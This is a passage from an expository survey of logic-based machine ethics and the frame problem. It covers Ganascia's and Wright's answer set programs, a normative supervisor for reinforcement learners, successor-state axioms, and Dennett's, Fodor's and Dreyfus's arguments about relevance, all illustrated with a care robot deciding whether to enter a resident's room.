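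For the care robot, "enter without permission to help someone who has fallen" passes the test. So does "enter without permission to dust", because entering would still be an effective way to dust if every robot did it. The test is therefore close to empty in the way Powers feared, since it forbids the dusting only if a designer adds a suitable fact, for example that residents would bolt their doors if robots came in at will.

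### Lying to a murderer

In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) wrote and ran three answer set programs, each representing a different ethical theory. He applied them to a problem that Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant debated, in which a friend is hiding in your house and a murderer asks you where he is.

The first program, which Ganascia calls Aristotelian, picks the least unjust action by comparing the worst consequences of each. He gave it the rules that telling the truth leads to murder and that lying and murder are both bad. The chosen action is telling the truth in half of the resulting answer sets and lying in the other half. To eliminate the answer sets that choose the truth, he had to add a line stating that a lie is better than a murder, and he concedes that no general principle in the program justifies that line.

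The Kantian program assigns everyone whatever maxim "I" adopt about answering questions, and it does not rank consequences. A constraint rejects any answer set in which nobody can be trusted. If "I" claim a right to lie, everyone does, and nobody can be trusted, so the program's solution is to tell the murderer the truth. When Ganascia added a rule making one named person, Peter, lie to prevent murders, the only effect was that nobody could trust Peter.

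Constant held that we owe the truth only to people who deserve it. Ganascia wrote this as a rule to tell the truth unless the listener does not deserve it. A listener does not deserve it when the worst consequence of telling it is worse than a lie. Every answer set now recommends lying, and Ganascia stresses that he did not have to state that lying is better than denouncing a friend. But he had already supplied that preference through the values the program takes from the first one, which make murder worse than any other act, including a lie. Those values also make a lie worse than any other act, including murder, but the new rule checks only whether murder is worse than a lie, not the reverse.

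If the man at the door instead intends to beat your friend savagely, the program gives your friend away. Ganascia's values cover only lies and murder, so nothing in the program makes a beating worse than a lie, and by its rules the man deserves the truth. Constant's principle would surely cover this case, but the program can apply it only to harms that someone has entered and ranked.

In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) makes a similar complaint about a companion paper in which Ganascia presents the three models. Wright argues that the answer sets merely reflect the programmer's encoding choices. He finds the same fault in a 2011 trolley program by Pereira and Saptawijaya. Their program forbids intentional killing, but its rule for throwing the switch already labels the resulting death unintentional, so the prohibition could never apply.

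### Leaving a slot for exceptions

Wright's own answer set programs leave the resolution of conflicts to somebody with the authority to resolve them. They deal with legal duties, because Wright thinks a machine that acts among people should follow public law, and that no programmer has the standing to settle what the law has left open. Every rule comes with an empty slot for exceptions. In simplified form:

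permissible(kill) ← self-defence, not qualified(rule 1)

qualified(rule 1) ← not permissible(kill)

The first line permits killing in self-defence unless something qualifies the rule. The second lets the solver assume an unspecified qualification. Wright adds a rule forbidding murder, which can be qualified in the same way, and then describes a shooting that meets the legal definitions of both murder and self-defence. A further constraint excludes making no ruling, which leaves two answer sets. One qualifies the rule against murder and permits the shooting, and the other qualifies the rule on self-defence and forbids it.

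A court or legislature then chooses. The common law accepts self-defence as a justification, so Wright writes it into the murder rule as a fixed exception, which leaves one answer set. The open slot remains for later cases. When Wright changes the facts so that the killer failed to retreat but was legally insane, and adds a rule excusing the insane, the rules conflict again and another decision is needed. Even a more specific rule does not automatically take priority. If killers should be punished, soldiers are killers, and soldiers should not be punished, giving priority to the narrower rule would excuse a soldier who had committed a war crime.

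The solver is useful for narrowing the options when there are many rules. Wright encodes the case of a witness who could protect someone by lying under oath. One rule requires truthful testimony, another permits lying to prevent harm, and a third requires lying to prevent harm. These three rules can be qualified in eight combinations. Some contradict one another, one makes no ruling, and three coherent rulings remain for a court to consider. In a later paper, *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright argues that the purpose of a logic of law is to expose conflicts in this way.

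Wright also suspects that belief revision, Powers's third view, might suit the law better than defaults do. A default system can keep two conflicting rules indefinitely and use a ranking to settle which one prevails, whereas a revision logic makes every amendment explicit, so anyone reading the rules can see what the law now is.

The slot allows an exception to the privacy rule only if the program also contains a rule that supports the opposite action. Suppose the designer has written the privacy rule but nothing about falls. After the thud, the solver can apply the rule or qualify it. Qualifying it leaves the program without a ruling, and the constraint rejects any answer that has none. The solver therefore applies the privacy rule, and the robot stays in the corridor.

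### Supervising a learning agent

Other researchers put the rules outside the agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, and nothing in the rewards need mention duties. In 2021 Neufeld and colleagues introduced a "normative supervisor", a separate module that checks the agent's options against a set of norms. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes how it works:

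1. A labelling function turns the current situation into a list of facts.
2. The supervisor combines these facts with the norms.
3. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent picks the best of the rest. If nothing is left, the supervisor recommends whatever violates the norms least.

The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, which has strict rules, rules that hold unless something defeats them, and rules that can only block another rule's conclusion. In one of Neufeld's examples, from traffic law, drivers may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A machine also needs rules stating that turning right counts as proceeding and what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object. The prover runs in time proportional to the size of the theory, so it avoids the exponential searches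 that can slow down Reiter's logic.

In the 2022 version, the supervisor punishes forbidden actions during training instead of blocking them. Neufeld tested it on a simplified Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts earns points. Earlier researchers had forbidden Pac-Man to eat ghosts. Neufeld instead required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and used the prover to derive from further norms what that ruled out. Two training methods produced the same policy, which matched the behaviour under the explicit ban, and the size of the punishment made no difference. The experiment shows that a learner can learn a duty stated in abstract terms, provided that someone has defined the terms. It has little bearing on unforeseen exceptions. For example, the norms above still forbid a car to go through a red light when a police officer waves it on.

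If the privacy rule and the help rule conflict and neither has priority, the prover derives neither duty. The 2022 supervisor penalizes only actions it can prove are forbidden, so the care robot could enter or stay out without penalty, and its choice would depend on its other rewards. A robot rewarded for finishing its cleaning round would probably keep cleaning.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) avoids this gap by giving every norm a numerical weight, which the designer must choose even for privacy. The agent's beliefs determine which norms apply, and the agent chooses the action whose violations have the smallest total weight. Because weights can be added, several minor duties can together outweigh a major one, which Horty's definition of defeat does not allow.

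### A law for a robot arm

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test with a robot's body and senses, though in simulation. A robot arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid to the opposite side. The central cell is off limits, but the robot can earn an exception. If a sign is yellow, the cube must first go to a check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the center until then, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the center. Otherwise the sign turns red and the robot must stop.

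A learned model predicts where each push will send the cube, and the planner discards any push that the rules forbid. Over 400 runs, this robot obeyed the law 64.7 per cent of the time and reached its goal in 66.2 per cent of runs. A robot with the same planner but no legal constraint obeyed the law about 11 per cent of the time.

Much of the remaining noncompliance came from errors in perception. The planner estimates the cube's position from a camera image, so it may classify a push as legal when the push in fact sends the cube into the center. When Waldner and colleagues added a safety margin for this uncertainty, compliance rose to 88.7 per cent. Compliance also differed drastically depending on how the law was read. "Keep out of the center" might apply to the cube's midpoint or to its whole footprint, and at each time step or all along its path. A care home would likewise have to decide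 whether a robot that reaches one arm through the doorway has entered the room.

In a second experiment, they added a rule partway through a run, requiring the cube to go back to its starting cell. The change could leave the robot in violation through no fault of its own. A fallback duty to leave a forbidden cell if already in one let it recover without reducing how often it reached its goal. So a person can amend such rules while the machine is working, but still has to write the amendment.

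### Can defaults be open-ended?

None of the systems built from lists of rules handled an exception that nobody had entered. The two Kantian systems did better on a few cases because they derive their verdicts from a general principle, but they needed hand-picked facts and descriptions.

This supports an objection to the whole approach. People can recognize an exception they have never considered, but a program that reasons from a default theory apparently cannot. Olson raises this objection to lists of moral axioms and argues that we cannot write out our moral intuitions in advance, because future conflicts and exceptions will call for further judgment. Any fact may defeat a default rule, but only if another rule connects that fact to the conclusion. If water starts to run out from under the resident's door, the robot stays where it is, because its rules about permission and falls imply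 nothing new.

The best reply, which draws on Wright's method, is that a default rule can be an incomplete statement of a duty, open to amendment. The law has grown this way, by adding defences such as self-defence and insanity to older prohibitions. On this view, the open-endedness belongs to the whole practice of applying rules, finding conflicts and revising the rules. The role of the logic is to keep each version consistent and show where a decision is needed.

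That is a good answer to the charge that default rules misrepresent moral rules, but it helps less when a new kind of case first arises. Wright's method alerts people to a problem when two written rules conflict, and the water under the door creates no conflict because only the privacy rule applies. The designer could add a default that sends for a nurse whenever something unusual happens, but the robot would then need a way to tell what is unusual, and "unusual" is no easier to define than "abnormal".

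## The frame problem in logic: stating what an action changes

Before a machine can judge an action, it needs a description of the action's effects. In Bentzen and Lindner's program, the modeller enters these by hand, which is manageable for a single trolley problem. A care robot acts all day in a building that its earlier actions have changed, so it has to work out the effects for itself. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that a reasoner using classical logic has particular trouble working out what an action leaves unchanged.

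McCarthy and Hayes were trying to prove that one person can get into conversation with another by looking up a number in the phone book and dialing it. The proof failed because nothing in their premises guaranteed that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number. They had to add that as a premise, and saw that a longer sequence of actions would need many more. They called this the frame problem.

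### Frame axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

1. After you paint an object a certain color, it has that color.
2. After you move an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose object A is red and in the house. A robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the rules. Rule 2 leaves open the possibility that moving an object changes its color, so the logic cannot rule it out. The designer can fix this with frame axioms, which state what an action leaves alone:

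3. Moving an object does not change its color.
4. Painting an object does not change its position.

Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms. A robot with 40 actions and 300 properties has 12,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes five properties, 200 of those pairs are real effects and the other 11,800 need frame axioms, most of them as trivial as "knocking on a door does not change the contents of the medicine cabinet". Adding a 41st action would require nearly 300 more. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the worst case at about twice the number of pairs, because a designer may need one axiom for a property that stays true and another for a property that stays false.

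### Persistence by default

People do not seem to store thousands of such facts. They assume that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise, which is the law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express this assumption because its exceptions are open-ended. For example, the robot might move object A into a pot of paint. A designer who adds that exception to frame axiom 3 without rewriting the axiom gets a contradiction. A default avoids this, and Reiter proposed one in the paper that introduced default logic. For the bedroom door it would read:

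closed before the action : closed after the action / closed after the action

If the door was closed, and nothing implies that the action opened it, the robot concludes that it is still closed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor has questioned whether most things stay the same, because the answer depends on which properties you count.

McCarthy proposed a similar solution using circumscription. He wrote one general axiom, that a fact persists through an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. If this had worked, this one would have replaced the 11,800 axioms.

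### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), tested the proposal on a very small example, which became famous as the Yale shooting problem. It has four axioms:

1. At the start, a man is alive.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots him, he is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
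4. Any fact persists through any event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

Someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots. Nothing in the axioms connects waiting with any change, so the gun should still be loaded and the man should die. But two models, or complete descriptions of what happens that satisfy the axioms, have minimal abnormality:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | What fails to persist |
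|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | his being alive, during the shot |
| Unintended model | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | the gun's being loaded, during the wait |

Each model contains exactly one abnormality, and no model can have fewer, because either the gun became unloaded or the man died. A reasoner reaches the unintended model by working backwards from the assumption that the man survives the shot. It infers from axiom 3 that the gun was not loaded, and concludes that the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. Since circumscription is cautious, the reasoner can conclude only that the man ends up either alive or dead.

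A care robot could make the same mistake about harm. Suppose it knows that an unconscious woman's hand is resting against a door, and that opening the door onto a hand breaks its fingers. It considers waiting a minute and then opening the door. Her fingers break in one minimal model, but in the other her hand moves away during the wait for no reason and she is unharmed. The robot therefore cannot conclude that its plan would hurt her.

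Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes when they expressed the example in Reiter's default logic. They noted that the intended model is the one in which abnormality occurs as late as possible, and that researchers were already developing logics with this preference. They objected that the preference alone then determines the conclusions and needs its own justification. It is also not always right, because if several years had passed before the shot, you would no longer assume that the gun was loaded. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes another way to choose between the models, by asking what reasons the axioms supply. The shot is a reason to expect a death, but there is no reason to expect the gun to become unloaded.

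The example was a weaker objection to Reiter's proposal than people thought at the time. As Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), Hanks and McDermott had used a default about abnormality instead of Reiter's default about persistence. Reiter's default gives the right answer if the designer writes each effect as a one-way rule, as answer set programming requires. Such a rule lets a program infer from the loaded gun that the man dies, but not from his survival that the gun was unloaded. The program then has no basis for concluding that the gun became unloaded during the wait, so only the intended outcome remains.

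### One axiom for each property

In 1991 Reiter published a second solution, which needs no defaults. It uses McCarthy's situation calculus, in which a situation is a history of actions and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The designer follows three steps to build one axiom for each property.

First, the designer lists every action that can make the property true and every action that can make it false. If the property is that the bedroom door is open, opening the door makes it true and closing the door makes it false.

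Second, the designer assumes that these lists are complete, so if the door was closed and is now open, somebody opened it. Andrew Haas had suggested axioms of this kind in 1987. In an example from Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (1990), if a robot was holding an object before an action but not after it, the action was putting the object down.

Third, the designer combines all this into a successor-state axiom. For a property F of an object x, it has the form:

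F(x, do(a, s)) ⇔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

Here γ⁺ covers all the ways that action a can make F true, and γ⁻ covers all the ways that it can make F false. For a door d, this becomes:

Open(d, do(a, s)) ⇔ a = open(d) ∨ (Open(d, s) ∧ a ≠ close(d))

In words, the door is open after an action exactly when the action was opening it, or it was already open and the action was not closing it. Suppose the door is closed and the robot knocks. Knocking is not opening, and the door was not already open, so it is still closed. The axiom holds for every action a, so it gives the same result when the robot calls out, waits or fetches a nurse, and it contains all the frame axioms for the door.

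The robot with 40 actions and 300 properties now needs 300 successor-state axioms and 40 axioms stating when each action is possible, for a total of 340 instead of as many as 24,000. It also needs premises stating that different names refer to different actions, so that "knock" and "open" cannot refer to the same action. The 40 actions form 780 pairs, each of which needs a premise, but a program can generate these. Soutchanski (2025) adds in *Introduction to Situation Calculus* that each successor-state axiom is fairly short because few actions affect any one property.

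The drawback of these savings is that the robot's conclusions now follow by ordinary deduction, so no new fact can make it withdraw them. If a draught blows the door open, the image from the robot's camera contradicts its axioms, and someone has to rewrite the axiom for doors to include draughts.

The robot may also have a lot of computing left to do. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the problem of representing what stays the same, which successor-state axioms solve, from the problem of inferring it. To describe the whole room after opening the door, the robot would have to apply all 300 axioms, mostly to conclude that a fact had not changed. Many programs avoid this by updating only the facts an action changes and leaving the rest of the stored description alone. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy.

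### Indirect effects

An action can change things that its description does not mention. If a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, the spoon moves too. If it opens a bedroom door with a walking frame leaning against the other side, the walking frame falls over. Researchers call the problem of deriving such indirect effects the ramification problem.

Reiter's method requires the designer to work out the indirect effects in advance and include them in the axioms, which Soutchanski calls a strong assumption. For example, the axiom for the walking frame's position would have to mention the opening of any door that the frame is leaning on. The Space Shuttle program, written in answer set programming, used an alternative, Reiter's default. The program checked whether astronauts could still maneuver the shuttle after several parts had failed. Flipping a switch directly changes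 only the switch's position, and its other effects depend on how the whole system is connected. According to Lifschitz, the program's designers chose the default because it let them describe the switch and the system separately, and successor-state axioms are hard to extend in this way.

General facts about how things are connected do not always determine an action's indirect effects. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are both on, and only the second switch is on. The robot turns on the first. The lamp should now light up, but the rule would also hold if the second switch went off instead and the lamp stayed dark. Each outcome involves one extra change, so choosing the outcome with the fewest changes does not settle which one occurs. The designer has to add that the switches control the lamp and not the reverse.

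For the care robot, a missing fact of this kind could be dangerous. Suppose its designer writes that no door can be open while someone is lying against it. If the resident is lying against her door and the robot tries to open it, the door might push her across the floor, which is an indirect effect, or her weight might keep it shut, which makes the action impossible. The sentence allows both, so the designer has to know which is true of this door and this robot. If the designer wrongly assumes that her weight would keep the door shut, the robot will conclude that there is no risk in trying.

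### Preconditions without end

The robot can open a door only if the door is unlocked, the robot's arm is free and the handle works. The hinges must also be sound, the frame must not be swollen from damp weather, and no chair can be wedged under the handle. This list has no natural end, a difficulty known as the qualification problem. If the designer lists only some of the necessary conditions, the robot can sometimes prove that an action is impossible, but can never prove that one is possible.

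Reiter's method deals with this by ignoring "minor" qualifications and treating the listed conditions as sufficient. A designer could instead use a default, so that the robot assumes it can open the door unless it has evidence of an obstacle. People seem to do something similar, but both methods can lead to a false belief about what the robot can do.

Such a belief can affect a moral decision. A robot might reasonably stay out of the bedroom because it can call a nurse instead. If it wrongly assumes that the call system works, neither the nurse nor the robot will come to the resident.

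### Judging harm and omissions

A duty not to harm covers indirect effects. If the robot opens a door and knocks a walking frame onto a woman's head, it is responsible for the injury even though its plan was only to open the door. For a duty to prevent harm, the robot also has to predict what would happen under different choices. Waiting in the corridor changes nothing in the bedroom, so to tell whether waiting is wrong, the robot has to compare what will happen to the woman if it waits with what would happen if it did something else.

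Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, show how a planning program can make these comparisons. Their model describes a situation by a list of variables. An action changes the variables named in its effects, and all the others keep their values, which takes care of the frame problem. The model can also include events outside the agent's control that happen at set times, such as a trolley rolling forward. The modeller assigns a positive or negative value to each action and fact. Two of their principles concern harm:

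- Do no harm: a plan is permissible if every bad fact in its outcome would still have occurred whichever of the plan's actions the agent had left out.
- The Asimovian principle, after the first of Asimov's laws: a plan is permissible if no alternative plan would have avoided any of the bad facts in its outcome.

Suppose the resident has fallen, and the model includes an event that makes her condition critical after an hour unless a nurse has come. If the robot does nothing, it satisfies the first principle, since it takes no action it could have left out. But it violates the Asimovian principle, because it could have called a nurse.

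The first principle considers every combination of omitted actions, which matters when two actions could each have caused the harm alone. Suppose the robot turns off the heating and opens a window, and either would have made the resident dangerously cold. Leaving out one action would not have helped her, so a test that omits one action at a time would count neither as a cause. Leaving out both would have kept her warm, so Lindner and colleagues' test forbids the plan.

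The definitions give less convincing results elsewhere. The Asimovian principle forbids every option in the trolley problem, because whoever dies, a different choice would have saved them. The first principle allows the robot to cause an injury if something else would have caused the same injury anyway. It also applies only to the final outcome, so it allows the robot to injure someone if the plan later heals the injury. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a modeller who objects to this could add a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and then stays true.

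These tests can also take a long time to compute. A plan with 20 actions has over a million combinations of actions to leave out, and Lindner and colleagues prove that checking the first principle is co-NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly confirm a violation once it has the right combination, but probably no method quickly settles every case. Checking the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder still, because the program has to search through all alternative plans. By comparison, a program can check whether a plan contains an intrinsically bad action by reading the plan once.

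Another group, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, bases moral judgments on the event calculus, a formal language for describing how events change facts. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), they wrote a simplified version of it as an answer set program. They added a model of causality so the program could determine what an agent was responsible for, and tested it on the trolley problem. Lindner and colleagues note that this program identifies causes from the form of the rules, without checking what would have happened otherwise. A later system, *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), also handles omissions and several actions at once. It keeps the description of how the world changes separate from the ethical principles, so a designer can apply several principles to the same events.

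Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, say they want to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. Action theories move part of it. In Ganascia's earlier program, the programmer had to state that telling the truth leads to murder, whereas a planner can derive the result of a long sequence of actions that nobody has considered as a whole. But the planner derives that result from the effects of each action, which the programmer still has to supply.

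### The assumption behind the solution

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", which is fair because a designer who knows what each action changes no longer has to list what it leaves unchanged. Reiter acknowledged the limits of his own solution by putting "sometimes" in the title of his 1991 paper. In its basic form, the method covers actions that have definite results, happen one at a time, take no time and have no unstated indirect effects. Researchers have since relaxed several of these restrictions.

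The solution still depends on the assumption that the designer has specified every effect. Lormand calls such assumptions "hugely and implausibly bold", because they require the designer to know all the possible causes of each kind of change. Brachman and Levesque's own example of a successor-state axiom shows what can go wrong. In their axiom, an object is broken after an action exactly when:

- the action was dropping the object, and the object is fragile;
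- the action was the explosion of a bomb next to it; or
- it was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

Suppose the care robot opens the bedroom door into a vase and breaks it. Opening a door is neither dropping the vase nor exploding a bomb, so the robot could have proved beforehand that the vase would not break. That conclusion is false because the designer left out a way for the vase to break, but the robot treats it as just as certain as a true one.

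The same thing happens with harm to people. If nobody has recorded that a machine coming through the door at night may terrify a resident with dementia, a robot that uses successor-state axioms can prove that she will stay calm. Even moral rules that rank her peace of mind above everything else will not stop it from going in. A robot that uses a persistence default is somewhat better off because it can withdraw the belief that she is calm once it hears her scream, but before it opens the door, it too believes that she will stay calm.

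Designers can reduce the danger by adding effects after each accident, or by getting help writing the list. *Principles2Plan* (2026), for example, describes a system in which a large language model guides the work of turning ethical principles into plans. But no list will include every effect of opening a door, down to the movement of the dust, so somebody has to decide which effects to include. That decision requires a view of what matters, which is the philosophers' wider relevance problem.

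## The moral frame problem: finding what matters to a duty

A complete list of the effects of opening a door would be of little use to a care robot, which would still have to find the few that matter in time to act on them. The robot must also select what is relevant from its records, and neither a default rule nor a successor-state axiom specifies that it should look up the resident's medication and ignore the color of her curtains. In the late 1970s, philosophers began calling this wider difficulty the "frame problem", and some computer scientists objected to their borrowing the name.

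### Dennett's three robots

The best-known account of the wider problem is a story in Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) about three robots that fail to save a battery from a bomb. One of them, R1, has a spare battery in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

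Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the color of the walls. The bomb explodes while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The third robot, R2D1, can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room putting thousands of irrelevant implications on a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

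R1 shows that a robot can have a fact in memory and fail to use it. R1D1 reasons correctly but takes too long. R2D1 is the most instructive because it can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, which is the ability the designers thought was missing. But it must derive an implication before it can reject it, so it does all of R1D1's work and also has to sort the results. Dennett concludes that a planner has to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first.

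A designer cannot make a system ignore irrelevant conclusions by adding axioms about relevance, because classical logic is monotonic. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that the system can still prove all the useless theorems and can now also prove that they are irrelevant.

More accurate knowledge would not be enough either. Suppose R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. It would still have to find the probability about the bomb among thousands of others. This is why Dennett denies that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, which concerns what to believe given the evidence. A care robot might know precisely how dangerous a fall is for a patient on blood thinners and still not retrieve that fact while standing at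 the patient's door.

### When to stop thinking

Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, his argument starts from science, where evidence for or against a theory can come from any field and nobody can rule out a field in advance. Fodor thought the same was true of working out the consequences of an action. Even the color of a resident's curtains can be relevant to a thud. If a neighbor across the courtyard rings to say that someone has collapsed behind a green curtain, the robot can use the color to find the right door.

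If anything may be relevant, a reasoner seems to need access to everything it believes. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, quote Fodor's objection that a person's beliefs are "vastly too large a space to have to search" just to decide whether clouds call for an umbrella. Yet people make such decisions easily. Fodor inferred that the more interesting kinds of human thinking are probably not computations, by which he meant step-by-step operations on sentence-like representations. He considered it a mystery what should replace computation in explaining them.

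Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI research from the 1960s onwards, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Minsky had proposed storing descriptions, which he called frames, of typical situations such as a birthday party, each with the facts that normally matter in it. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that a program must recognize what situation it is in before it can choose a frame, and that this requires knowing which features of the situation matter.

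Suppose the care robot has a frame for a quiet evening, which lists permissions, and one for a medical emergency, which lists medication and recent falls. The thud should make it switch to the emergency frame. But the quiet-evening frame does not include thuds, so the robot needs a further frame for choosing between frames, and then some way of determining when to use that one, which Dreyfus calls a regress.

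A designer can stop the regress by wiring in a response that needs no frame, so that any loud noise starts the emergency routine. Dreyfus's criticism of the robots Rodney Brooks built at MIT also applies to this design. Those robots kept no internal description of the world and continually checked their sensors. Dreyfus considers them an important advance, but says they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to a small set of features fixed beforehand. A robot with a noise alarm would likewise miss a woman who slid quietly out of her chair.

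Dreyfus thinks that experience changes how a situation looks to skilled people and that the situation then draws a response from them, without their picking relevant facts out of a store. On this view, an experienced carer simply hears the thud as a fall. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) summarizes the diagnosis as the claim that the frame problem comes partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

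People can find what is relevant, and people are physical systems, so some physical system can do it. Neither Fodor nor Dreyfus shows that a machine cannot. Fodor's argument, if it works, rules out machines that reason in one particular way, and Dreyfus's rules out machines that depend on explicit descriptions at every level. That would still be a problem for much of machine ethics, since a program that applies written moral rules to a list of facts is a machine of this kind.

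### Bounded rationality and the global workspace

One reply is that Fodor and Dreyfus ask too much. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a reasoner with limited time and computing power should not be judged by the standards of one without limits, an idea known as bounded rationality. A bounded reasoner stops early and sometimes gets things wrong, but so do people. Dennett mentions how people commonly plan how to move a piano and then get stuck on an obstacle that anyone could have foreseen. He suggests that people get by with sloppy plans because they remember stories about other people's blunders and check their progress often. A care robot could likewise think for five seconds, knock, listen, and think again.

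This means a robot need not be certain that it has missed nothing. Fodor replies that someone must still decide what the robot considers and what it leaves out. A time limit determines when the robot stops thinking, but not what it thinks about until then. With a five-second limit, R1D1 would still spend its time on irrelevant facts, such as the color of the walls.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work*, complains that Fodor models human reasoning on what scientists have achieved together over millennia. Everyday common sense achieves far less, so the gap between people and programs may be smaller than Fodor supposed. This is a fair point about the care home, where nobody expects a carer at a bedroom door to discover a connection that would take a research team ten years. But she should still remember the blood thinners, and there are a great many ordinary connections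 of that sort.

Shanahan and Baars question whether a large store of beliefs is an obstacle. If a program keeps its data in a suitable order, the number of steps needed to find an item grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so finding one fact among a billion takes about 30 comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a web search for "banana" and "mandolin", which finds every page containing both words in a fraction of a second. It adds that this does not settle the matter, because the person searching has supplied the words, and the puzzle is how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant. Similarly, the care robot can look up "blood thinners" at once, but only if something prompts it to.

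Shanahan and Baars propose that the prompting comes from many processes running side by side. They draw on global workspace theory, which Baars developed as an account of consciousness. In a global workspace design:

1. Each specialist process watches for its own kind of thing.
2. When it finds something, it competes with the others for access to a shared workspace. In a simple version, each process rates the relevance of its own finding and the highest rating wins.
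3. The system broadcasts the winning information to all the specialists.
4. The broadcast may set off further specialists, and the competition starts again.

They give the example of an inkblot that looks like an elephant. In the view they attribute to Fodor, a central process checks whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and eventually an elephant. In a global workspace, a process that constantly checks for elephant shapes responds directly. They call the design of Dennett's robot "absurd" because it goes through a long list one item at a time.

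At the bedroom door, a sound specialist might put "possible fall" into the workspace. This would activate a medication specialist that had been inactive all evening, and it would bring up the blood thinners without a search of the records. No specialist would react to the curtains, so the central process would spend no time on them, which answers the problem R2D1 faced.

It does not fully answer Fodor's rejoinder, because the boundary now depends on the specialists and their ratings. If the sound specialist rates its findings too highly, the robot bursts in whenever somebody drops a book. If the medication specialist responds only to the word "bleeding", the robot overlooks the blood thinners listed in the file. A designer has to set these thresholds, or the robot has to learn them.

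The search can also still take a lot of computation. Shanahan and Baars consider programs that reason by analogy, which have to find a useful old case among many stored ones. In the worst case, the running time of one such program, ARCS, grows with the square of the number of cases, so ten times as many cases can take a hundred times as long. Shanahan and Baars accept that this gives their argument only modest support. Another program, MAC/FAC, first runs a quick, crude filter over all the cases and then compares the few that remain in detail. This is faster, but the filter may discard an old case that resembles the new one only in its underlying structure.

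In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers offers a different design, in which sentences of natural language combine the outputs of specialized parts of the mind. He too thinks his design could run in a reasonable time. Proposals like these make it hard to maintain that the relevance problem is insoluble in principle. A designer still has the practical job of drawing a boundary around what counts as relevant that is good enough for the task.

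### Two moral tasks

Drawing that boundary is harder when the robot has moral duties, because it may have to notice things that have nothing to do with its own goal. R1's goal was to get its battery, so only effects on the battery and on itself mattered. A robot fetching a mop must also notice if it is about to run over somebody's hearing aid.

The phrase "moral frame problem" has no fixed definition. Some writers use it for a robot's difficulty in predicting morally important consequences, and others for its difficulty in recognizing morally important features. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons connect the frame problem with the question of whether general principles can capture morality at all. It helps to distinguish prediction from recognition, because a robot can be good at one and bad at the other.

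Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, give two examples while discussing Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. In the first, a robot asked for water serves a glass full of dangerous bacteria. As far as it knows, it breaks no law, because it has not foreseen the effect. In the second, a robot sees a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier. It may predict the cut precisely and still mistake the surgeon for an attacker, because it has missed the features that make this a treatment.

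Better prediction would have prevented only the first mistake. A care-home robot with a perfect simulator could work out where the door will swing, whether it will hit the resident and how loudly she will shout. But it could not learn by simulating the door that a note in her file, in which she refused to let machines into her room, gives it a reason to stay out.

Lin and colleagues argue that programming a robot with either of the usual kinds of ethical theory runs into "a version of the frame problem". A utilitarian robot has to estimate the consequences of every available action for everyone it might affect, and may run out of time before it finds the best one. A robot with a list of duties must recognize which duty a situation calls for and have the information needed to apply it. They add that either robot would need to know a good deal about human psychology, and conclude that the computational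 load is impossible.

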